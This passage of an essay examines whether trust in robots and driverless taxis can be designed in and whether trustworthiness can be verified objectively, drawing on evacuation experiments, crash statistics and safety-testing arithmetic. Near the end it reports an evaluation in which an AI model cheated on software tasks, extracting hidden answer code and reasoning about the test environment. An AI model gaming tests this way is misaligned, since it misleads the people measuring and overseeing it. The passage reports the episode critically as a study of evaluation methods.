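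Designers can also raise trust in ways that have little to do with competence. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites research in which politeness, human-like faces and speech tended to increase trust in robots. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) reports that people trusted a robot that paid attention to them even if it was wrong. Participants took turns with the robot to search for symbols on cubes, then solved puzzles after seeing its recommended answers. They were warned that the robot was still in training and might make mistakes, but were not told how well they or the robot had done.

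These results count against the broad version of Tate's claim. If a designer can make people trust a robot by having it pay attention to them, then some trust can be built in, though it isn't the appropriate kind.

### Whether explanations help people judge a machine

Engineers who want to build appropriate trust into a system usually propose that it explain its advice, as the Trust V's designers did. It is important to test whether an explanation helps people both accept good advice and reject bad advice, because one that increases agreement with both only makes the machine more persuasive.

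Counting correct decisions can hide the difference. Suppose a remote operator receives 100 plans from driverless taxis, and 80 are sound. Without explanations, she approves 70 percent of both the sound and the unsound plans. With explanations, she approves 90 percent of both.

| | Sound plans approved (of 80) | Unsound plans approved (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 | 14 | 62 |
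| With explanations | 72 | 18 | 74 |

The explanations seem to have improved her work by 12 points, but she is no better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. She gains only because most plans are sound, and four more unsound plans now reach the street.

In an experiment published in 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a chatbot. When the chatbot explained its answers, people relied on it more, whether or not the answers were correct. They relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot gave its sources or when its explanation contained contradictions. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had similarly found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right.

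Explanations have done better where people could easily check them. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, using mazes with solutions proposed by an AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. A clickable source works similarly. This suggests that the driverless taxi's screen should highlight the cones the car has detected, so that the operator can compare them with the camera picture. A message saying that the car has "assessed the work zone" gives her nothing to check.

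Transparency can also help without affecting trust. In *Transparent Automated Advice*, a more transparent display cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and slightly reduced how hard people felt they were working, but their trust stayed about the same. Such a display would meet a goal of faster decisions but not a goal of building in trust.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that explanations made people in a simulated emergency more inclined to follow a robot when a crowd was going another way. Whether that would save lives or endanger them depends on whether the robot or the crowd knows about a blocked exit. Razin and Alexander describe research in which the mere appearance of transparency was enough to reassure people who weren't motivated to study the content, so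 an empty explanation might reassure them as well as a true one.

### Following a robot that has just failed

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot they had reason to doubt. The robot led each of 26 volunteers through a building to a meeting room. With half of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled there. While each volunteer was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot then pointed toward an exit at the back of the building. The volunteers could instead leave by the door they had come in through, which had an exit sign.

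All 26 participants followed the robot. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed six people toward a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway, and only two of them left the way they had come. GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute involved, reports that the US Air Force's basic research office and an endowed university chair funded the work.

*The Development of Overtrust* recounts that the researchers hadn't expected this, because people in their earlier virtual experiments had not followed a faulty robot. It suggests that people in danger may be glad to pass responsibility to someone or something else. The researchers themselves thought the volunteers saw the robot as an authority, CBS News reported.

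The study doesn't show that the volunteers trusted the robot. They may have followed it because smoke left them little time to think. They also knew they were in an experiment, and may have assumed that no university would lead them into a real fire. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, acknowledges that it is hard to stage a convincing emergency. Razin and Alexander report that, in some experiments, people followed robots into danger without trusting them or thinking they were competent.

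Later simulations did not reproduce the unanimous result. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual experiment in which either one robot led the person all the way to the exit or stationary robots pointed the person from one to the next. Some participants had seen the robot make mistakes earlier, and some saw a crowd running in the other direction.

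| What the participant had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake and no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake but no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, but a crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd going the other way | Less than 12% | 3% |

Here, the robot's earlier mistakes did make people less likely to follow it. If the true rate in the 2016 experiment had also been 60 percent, the chance that all 13 people who had seen the robot fail would follow it was only about 1 in 770, so real smoke or a real robot probably made some difference. But Wagner also says that physical experiments meant to check his laboratory's simulations have had mixed results. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that nearly 70 people had taken part in a newer series of physical trials,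 and that most people in a simulation followed the crowd rather than the robot.

The table is good evidence that design affects behavior. Having the robot lead the way nearly tripled the share of people who followed it when nothing had gone wrong. The results are less encouraging about whether people trust robots appropriately, because more people followed a leading robot that had just made a mistake (60 percent) than followed pointing robots that had made none (27 percent). If people were matching their trust to the evidence, one would expect the robot's record to matter more than how it guided them, even though a robot that took a wrong turn earlier may still be able to find the way out.

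No authority had certified any of these robots, and people will readily follow an uncertified machine. This casts doubt on the National Research Council's claim that certification is "necessary" for trust. The committee presumably meant that it is necessary for trust that people have good reason to feel.

### Driverless taxis and public opinion

Driverless taxis allow a test outside the laboratory because researchers have measured both their crashes and what people think of them. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* of 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with no one at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars had about 92 percent fewer pedestrian-injury crashes per mile and about 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse.

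All the researchers worked for Waymo, which funded the study, though the company's crash counts came from reports it must file with the federal government. Serious crashes were rare, so the 85 percent figure is quite uncertain. The comparison also left out freeways, so it does not apply to California's later freeway order.

Public trust was much lower than these figures might suggest. In a survey that the motoring organization AAA ran and paid for in early 2025, 13 percent of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, and about 60 percent said they were afraid to. The question covered self-driving vehicles in general, so some drivers may have been thinking of other companies' cars, and few are likely to have read research on traffic injuries.

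J.D. Power, a market-research company that sells its studies to the car industry, reported in 2025 that about three-quarters of robotaxi riders had confidence in fully self-driving technology, compared with about a fifth of people who had never ridden in one. Both surveys predate the freeway order, and opinions may have changed since.

People who already trust the cars are more likely to ride in them, so the gap in trust between riders and others doesn't prove that riding in a well-designed car produces trust. If riding changed nobody's mind, trusting people would have to be about 12 times as likely as others to take a ride to produce a gap this large. That could be true, since a frightened person has little reason to try a robotaxi when an ordinary taxi is available. Both effects probably contribute, but the survey can't show how much each one does.

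The National Research Council cites a 2011 Purdue University survey by Alice Tam in which only 8 percent of people supported flying passengers in an autonomous aircraft with no pilot on board. Support rose to 77 percent if a pilot on board could intervene in an emergency. For cargo flights, it rose from 63 to 90 percent. The crew is part of the design of the human-autonomy system, so one design decision greatly changed what people said about an aircraft that had not been built. Keeping a pilot on board would also remove much of the saving that an airline might want from autonomy.

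A company can also win trust before its product has earned it. Razin and Alexander report that in early 2022 the public trusted Tesla more than any other company to develop safe autonomous vehicles, although its cars accounted for 91 percent of reported crashes involving self-driving features. They blame overtrust for many of these crashes. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tesla had far more such cars on the road than its rivals and its cars could report crashes automatically. These features also required a driver to keep watching. Still, the case shows that public trust in a company isn't a reliable guide to how well its drivers and machines work together.

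### The defenders' reply

Engineers who speak of building trust in can answer that Tate has set an impossible standard. Car makers build in safety, and people take this to mean that the cars are less likely to hurt anyone, even though a drunk driver can still crash. Building in trust could likewise mean making appropriate trust more likely, and on this view no one serious has promised more. Reliable advice, sources that people can check and a robot that leads the way have all changed what people believe or do.

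The first part of the reply seems right to me. The watch comparison is misleading if it makes design sound irrelevant to trust, and Tate himself says designers should try to anticipate how their choices will affect the people working with a machine.

Some serious researchers do claim that good design will produce trust. Palmer and colleagues qualified their claim in a footnote, but Lyons and colleagues wrote in 2017 that AI designs with more transparency "will not only engender operator trust" but should also balance trust among operators, certifiers and designers. The experiments on explanations don't support so confident a "will." In 2019 Horacio Rozanski, the chief executive of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, called for a national strategy that would advance AI "by building in trust" that it is safe, ethical and accountable. Although a chief executive's slogan may be philosophically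 weak, it can greatly influence what a company sells and what a government thinks it has bought.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about where design ends. Razin and Alexander want developers to involve operators from the beginning, which many engineers would call good design. Tate calls trial and error with users "a very different notion of 'building in.'" Lyons and colleagues would even count an operator's course as part of testing. If design and testing include everything anyone does to help people trust a system appropriately, they can by definition produce whatever trust is possible, and Tate would object only to calling that work "building in" trust.

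### Budgets and responsibility

The name still matters, because it affects who pays for the work and who has to do it. Suppose a navy buys mine-hunting drones whose maker has promised built-in trust. When money runs short, the program office keeps the expensive explanation screen and cancels a month of operator training, since the drones supposedly come with trust built in. The operators then leave the drones in storage. The navy blames the maker for failing to deliver trust, and the maker blames the operators for not reading the screen. If the contract had described trust as Tate does, someone would have had the job and the budget to introduce the drones to the operators.

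The National Research Council recommended eight high-priority research projects, with stakeholder trust as a separate project from verification, validation and certification. It named four of the eight as the most urgent and difficult, including the certification project but not the one on stakeholder trust.

Making developers responsible for trust itself could also give them the wrong incentive. A developer whose bonus depends on users' trust scores can raise them by improving the machine, which is slow and expensive, or more cheaply by making it polite, attentive and full of explanations. Razin and Alexander note that vendors generally have an interest in maximizing trust. It would be better to hold developers responsible for how well the machine works and how easily people can tell when it is failing. The organization that deploys the machine should be responsible for training its operators,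 and a regulator can require evidence that both have done their part.

The disagreement is partly about words, but I think only the dispute over budgets and responsibility is worth having. Tate's argument is stronger there, provided nobody takes it as permission to put off dealing with trust until after delivery.

### An experiment that could settle more of it

An experiment with remote taxi operators could measure how much design achieves on its own. The developers would build two interfaces for the same driving software, a plain one and the best they could make for helping operators judge the car. They would have to finish both before meeting any of the operators in the study, though they could test earlier versions on other people. The researchers would then randomly assign each operator to one of the interfaces, and to either a short briefing or a full course that included situations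 the car handles badly.

All the operators would review the same mixture of sound and unsound plans, and the researchers would record how often they approved each kind. If operators with the better interface and a short briefing did almost as well as those with the better interface and the full course, the engineers could fairly claim to have built in most of the appropriate trust that known methods can produce. If operators needed the course before the interface helped them, Tate would be right that design isn't enough. If the better interface raised approval of sound and unsound plans alike, it would have made operators more likely to agree without making their trust more appropriate.

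To detect an improvement from 75 to 85 percent correct decisions with reasonable confidence, the study would need about 250 independent decisions in each of the four groups. Each operator could make many decisions, but one person's decisions tend to resemble one another, so a handful of operators would not be enough. The researchers should also test the operators again after a few months, since they may stop noticing an interface that works on the first day.

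Passengers need a different experiment because they choose whether to ride. A city could offer free robotaxi rides by lottery and later survey everyone who entered, including winners who never used their ride. Chance would decide who got the offer, so any difference in trust between winners and losers would come from the offer and not from their earlier opinions. The survey would still miss people too frightened to enter the lottery, and a company that wanted to know about them would have to ask them separately. Waymo has the cars to run such a lottery, but someone else should run the survey.

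## Can trustworthiness be verified objectively?

Researchers can test whether taxi operators reject unsound plans only if someone already knows which plans are unsound. In a laboratory, researchers know because they plant the errors themselves in a few hundred plans. Nobody can identify every unsound plan in advance for all the situations a fleet will meet in a year on the road, yet calibrated trust and assurance both require someone to find out how trustworthy the fleet is.

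Tate thinks that people can verify trustworthiness objectively. But he also says that objective trust varies with the observer, which raises the question of what the word "objective" adds to "Justified Objective Trust", his heading for assurance.

### Three meanings of "objective"

People call a claim objective for at least three reasons: it is true regardless of what anyone believes, others can check it, or everyone must reach the same verdict about it.

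Suppose a bridge can carry 20 tons but will collapse at 25, whether or not anyone knows it. Once engineers have loaded it with 20 tons of sandbags and published their measurements, a stranger can check that it can carry that weight. But a farmer with a 3-ton tractor would be right to trust the bridge and a haulier with a 30-ton truck would be right not to, because whether to trust it also depends on the load.

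Tate needs a different meaning of "objective" for each of his statements. His comparison of learning machines with early bridges assumes that whether a machine is trustworthy doesn't depend on what anyone believes. For assurance, he needs evidence that others can check, because an official can't justify her confidence if she can't show anyone her grounds for it. Even good grounds don't guarantee that the machines are trustworthy, since a dangerous fleet may have been lucky during its tests. When he denies that objective trust is the same for all observers, he means only that they need not all reach the same verdict. His statements are therefore consistent, though "checkable" would have been a better word for the heading.

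Some of Tate's reasons for expecting different verdicts are better than others. Observers differ in their priorities and tolerance for risk, which can justify different decisions. They also differ in technical knowledge and, he adds, in emotional needs, which affect what persuades them. But a passenger's inability to follow a calculation isn't evidence that it is wrong.

### How much a clean record can prove

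Even a simple factual claim, such as "these cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do", can be very hard to check, because deaths are so rare that measuring their rate reliably takes a huge number of miles.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at rate *p* would complete it only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, *n* is about 3/*p*. Showing with that confidence that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

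In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers on American roads were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 driverless cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance.

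One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even though one death in that distance is only about a fifth of the human rate. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, if the rate were about the same as the human rate. Kalra and Paddock point out that better cars are harder to measure because testers have fewer failures to count.

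Someone who cares about a different harm or accepts a lower level of confidence needs evidence from far less driving. The table applies the same formula to Kalra and Paddock's rates for human drivers.

| Harm counted | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed for 50% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 64 million | 275 million | 422 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 0.9 million | 3.9 million | 6.0 million |
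| Reported crashes | 190 | 0.4 million | 1.6 million | 2.4 million |

The largest figure is more than 1,000 times the smallest. None of the confidence levels is absurd, since car makers sometimes use 50 percent for components, but 50 percent would be a strange standard for judging a whole car's risk of killing people.

Safety engineers who discussed the RAND report on a mailing list made their own choices about what evidence would be enough. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, proposed counting crashes rather than deaths, because seat belts and air bags will still prevent most crashes from being fatal. He estimated from RAND's graph that this would require about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. In the same discussion, Squair (2016) said he would personally be comfortable after a couple of months of realistic road trials.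 Inverse's *Google, Tesla Rack Up the Miles* quotes Paddock herself as saying that the question of enough data "goes back to what's important to people."

Bishop's proposal makes testing practical, but it relies on crashes leading to deaths about as often in driverless cars as in other cars. That might not be true, because a car that almost never scrapes a bumper could still fail to detect a stopped truck at 65 miles an hour. A million miles without a crash would also be hard to achieve. Google's test cars were in 11 crashes over about 1.3 million miles up to 2015, though seven were too minor to require a report to the state.

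### What people believed before the test

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95 percent confidence in the RAND figure means that cars worse than the limit would produce such a clean record at most 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the cars are safe. To calculate that chance, an assessor also has to say how likely the cars were to be safe before the test. Statisticians call this starting belief a prior, and they call updating it with evidence Bayesian inference.

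A prior can easily include unjustified assumptions. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for only a partial belief, such as "I am 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000." They then use the complete prior that fits this belief and leads to the least confidence after the test. They call the method conservative Bayesian inference.

Under their theorem, the amount of road testing needed depends heavily on the assessor's starting belief. Suppose a developer aims for cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor wants to be 95 percent sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers in terms of deaths. If she starts 10 percent confident that the developer has reached its goal, she needs about 480 million miles without a death. If she starts at 50 percent, she needs about 270 million, and at 90 percent, about 70 million. An assessor who starts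 at 95 percent needs no road testing, so her basis for that figure should be examined.

Two regulators could therefore read the same records, apply the same limit and still disagree about whether the fleet has met it. But starting beliefs can be based on evidence too, so the fleet's death rate isn't a matter of opinion. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing these beliefs on the share of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that turned out after long use to be free of dangerous faults. Few driverless cars yet have long histories to compare.

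*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that fairly high starting confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount. A researcher who works on these methods is more cautious in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post. He writes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence people had beforehand.

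### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the car has the same chance of failing on every mile. A software update can change that chance, and the new version starts with no recorded miles.

Suppose each of 3,000 robotaxis drives 100 miles a day. The fleet would cover 275 million miles in about two and a half years. If the company improved the software every month, each version would drive only about 9 million miles, which is too few to provide enough evidence about its safety. Even if no one died in those miles, the company could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the version's death rate was below about 33 per 100 million miles, which is 30 times the human rate.

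Discarding all the evidence from earlier driving seems wasteful, especially after a small change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticize assessors for usually keeping either all the old evidence or none of it, and they work out how to keep part of it. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The share of difficult scenarios falls from 14 to 9 percent, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter.

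After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, she can be at least 84.4 percent confident that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises her confidence to about 89.9 percent, about as much as another 120 summer scenarios would have. Further winter driving raises it less and less, because it can't remove her doubt about whether winter and summer are comparable.

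The car's software stays the same throughout this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. Updates are probably harder to assess than a change of season. Weather records can show that summer has less rain, but nobody has a similar record for a retrained vision system, which may fix 100 known mistakes and introduce one that no test covers. The assessor would need evidence for her confidence that the new version is "no worse", and the less she had, the less she could rely on the miles driven with the old version.

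Systems can also change without an official update. Razin and Alexander note that testers of traditional equipment could eventually stop and assume that its reliability would change only slowly. A system that keeps learning may get better in one place and worse in another. Even one that has stopped learning can become outdated as the world comes to differ from its training data, for example when a city repaints its bus lanes. Razin and Alexander propose continuing to test a system after it enters service. That helps people notice a decline, but it also means that a regulator can be confident in the system only for a limited time.

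### Simulation, proof and monitoring

Developers can learn about a car without waiting for it to drive hundreds of millions of miles. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously by 2020 and simulated more than 10 billion. If a simulated mile counted as much as a real one, Waymo would have met RAND's figure 36 times over.

But the same simulator error can affect every simulated mile. If the simulator doesn't reproduce low sun on a wet road, 10 billion simulated miles won't test how a vehicle handles it. Testing of the Patriot missile system before the 2003 invasion of Iraq had this weakness. Razin and Alexander report that the tests included a few intercepts against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Many of the tens of thousands of friendly flights in the war had features missing from all of these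 tests.

Razin and Alexander say that a simulator with crude scenery may be enough to test many of a machine's decisions, as long as it is realistic in the respects being tested. Simulation is therefore good for finding failures and repeating dangerous situations cheaply, but it is weaker evidence that no other failures exist.

In a formal proof, engineers describe a program and its requirements mathematically, then prove that the program meets the requirements for every input the description allows. This avoids the 3/*p* problem because the proof covers all those inputs at once. However, Zhao and colleagues report that engineers can't yet prove that the design of a driverless car's core machine-learning software is correct. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, add that complete assurance may be impossible for any system with a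 very large range of possible inputs. A proof also covers only what the engineers described. For example, proving that a car brakes for every pedestrian its sensors report doesn't show that it will brake for a pedestrian the sensors miss.

Engineers can verify a simple safety system more easily than the complicated system it monitors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which one part of the software proposes what the car should do and a checker approves or rejects the proposal. If the checker rejects it, a fallback brings the car to a safe state.

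This can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the planner proposes something dangerous once in 100,000 miles, and the checker misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the car will do something dangerous only once in 100 million miles. Testing the whole car for that rate would take about 300 million miles. Testing the parts would take about 300,000 miles for the planner and 3,000 dangerous proposals for the checker, though the tester would rely on two uncertain results instead of one.

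The saving depends on the planner and the checker failing independently, as it did with the two engines of an airliner. If fog that blinds both causes one in 100 dangerous proposals, dangerous actions become about 11 times as common. Testers who examined the two parts separately on clear days would not discover this.

Monitoring a car in service also has the advantage of checking the software the car is actually running. It could let an operator stop a car before it hurts anyone, but it doesn't show a regulator in advance how often operators will need to do this.

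### Choices inside a measurement

Somebody also has to decide what a monitor's records should contain. Salako and Muhammad give an invented example in which a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong. Two are false alarms, which might make a car brake for no reason, and two are missed dangers, which might let it hit someone. A log that records only "four failures" would look the same if all four had been missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who use such coarse records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

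Deciding whether the checker was right can also be difficult. If it makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers would have reacted, so the result depends on their model of those drivers.

An evaluation of a general-purpose AI model shows how much a single scoring rule can change a result. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts.

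| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Each way of handling cheating measures something slightly different. A manager who wants the work done as instructed should count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know what the model could do if it worked honestly might prefer to exclude those attempts, but that removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get a passing score by any means.

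The choice of how to count cheating doesn't seriously undermine the evaluation's objectivity, because METR said what it counted as cheating and published the result under each rule, so readers can see how much the choice matters. A company that published only the 270-hour figure would have misled nearly everyone, even though the calculation was real. METR also concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its best rivals, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

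Outsiders were limited in what they could check. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the review was for confidential information and didn't alter its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. Models may also recognize tests and behave differently in them. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

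### Relative to a party, or a fact?

Razin and Alexander call trustworthiness a "context-relative and dynamic" property of a system because it varies with the trusting party's goals and the risk. On this view, one can't judge whether a taxi is trustworthy without specifying who is trusting it and what they want from it.

Chance and colleagues seem to take the opposite view, since they say trustworthiness results from objective assessment against appropriate standards. But the objective part of their assessment starts after people have chosen the standard. They define the qualities to be assessed partly by stakeholders' views, and where standards are missing, as they are for fairness and adaptability, they would ask groups of experts and stakeholders to decide which qualities matter.

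That suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. The ladder's owner decides which window to clean, but whether the ladder reaches that window is a fact. Likewise, a regulator might claim that taxis running a particular version of the software injure fewer than 40 people per 100 million miles on dry streets in one district. That claim is true or false for everyone, including a cyclist who thinks 40 is far too many. If she wants the limit to be 10, whether the taxis meet it is a separate factual question.

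Razin and Alexander's position is stronger when people disagree about what to measure. They report that many types of algorithmic fairness are mathematically incompatible. For example, a taxi company can give every district the same number of cars per resident or the same waiting time, but usually not both, because cars in a spread-out suburb have farther to drive. Both are easy to measure, but measuring them more precisely won't show which one is fair.

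Overall comparisons have the same problem. Suppose one car causes 0.5 deaths and 300 crashes per 100 million miles, while another causes 1 death and 100 crashes. Most people would probably choose the first, but an insurer that mainly pays for minor damage might choose the second. To judge which car is more trustworthy overall, someone has to decide how many minor crashes are as bad as a death.

Even a failure rate depends on the mix of conditions in which it was measured. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe a car's operating conditions by how often each kind of scenario occurs, because the same car will fail more often where difficult scenarios are more common. A nurse who takes a taxi home only after midnight encounters a different mix of scenarios from the fleet as a whole, so the fleet's average failure rate doesn't measure her risk.

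The parties can write these choices into the claim by specifying the kind of fairness, the weight of each harm and the mixture of conditions. Whether the system meets the claim is then a matter of fact again. This seems the better view for an authority to adopt, because if the parties write the claim before the test, the developer can't answer a bad result by saying that it had different goals.

In practice, nobody can write down every condition. "Dry streets in one district" leaves unclear whether parade days count. If every attempt to complete the claim omits something that matters to one of the parties, a fully stated fact may be more of an ideal than something officials can use.

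An experiment could show how serious this problem is. Researchers would give the same written claim and raw evidence to a developer, a regulator, an insurer and an engineer chosen by a cyclists' group. Each would separately estimate the probability that the claim is true and then say whether they would let the taxis operate. If their estimates were close but their decisions differed, they would be disagreeing about goals and risk, and the claim would count as objective.

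If their probabilities differed, the researchers would ask for reasons, share any evidence that only some of the parties had, and ask again. They would then compare the estimates with the fleet's later record. A party whose doubts proved correct would have noticed a fact that the others had missed. If the parties turned out to have counted different things as an injury or a dry street, the researchers would have to rewrite the claim and repeat the exercise. If the parties still disagreed after several rewrites, Razin and Alexander would be right that trustworthiness is relative in a way that stating the use and the threshold doesn't fix.

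The engineers' emails on the mailing list hint at what might happen. Bishop took his million miles from RAND's own graph, and Squair objected to the amount of evidence rather than to the arithmetic. They disagreed about what to count and how much was enough. Two emails are limited evidence, though, and nobody had asked either man for a probability.

Such an experiment should test a claim about injuries rather than deaths. At 300,000 miles a day, a fleet with the human injury rate would produce nearly 40 injuries in about five and a half months, while the expected number of deaths over the same distance would be about half of one.
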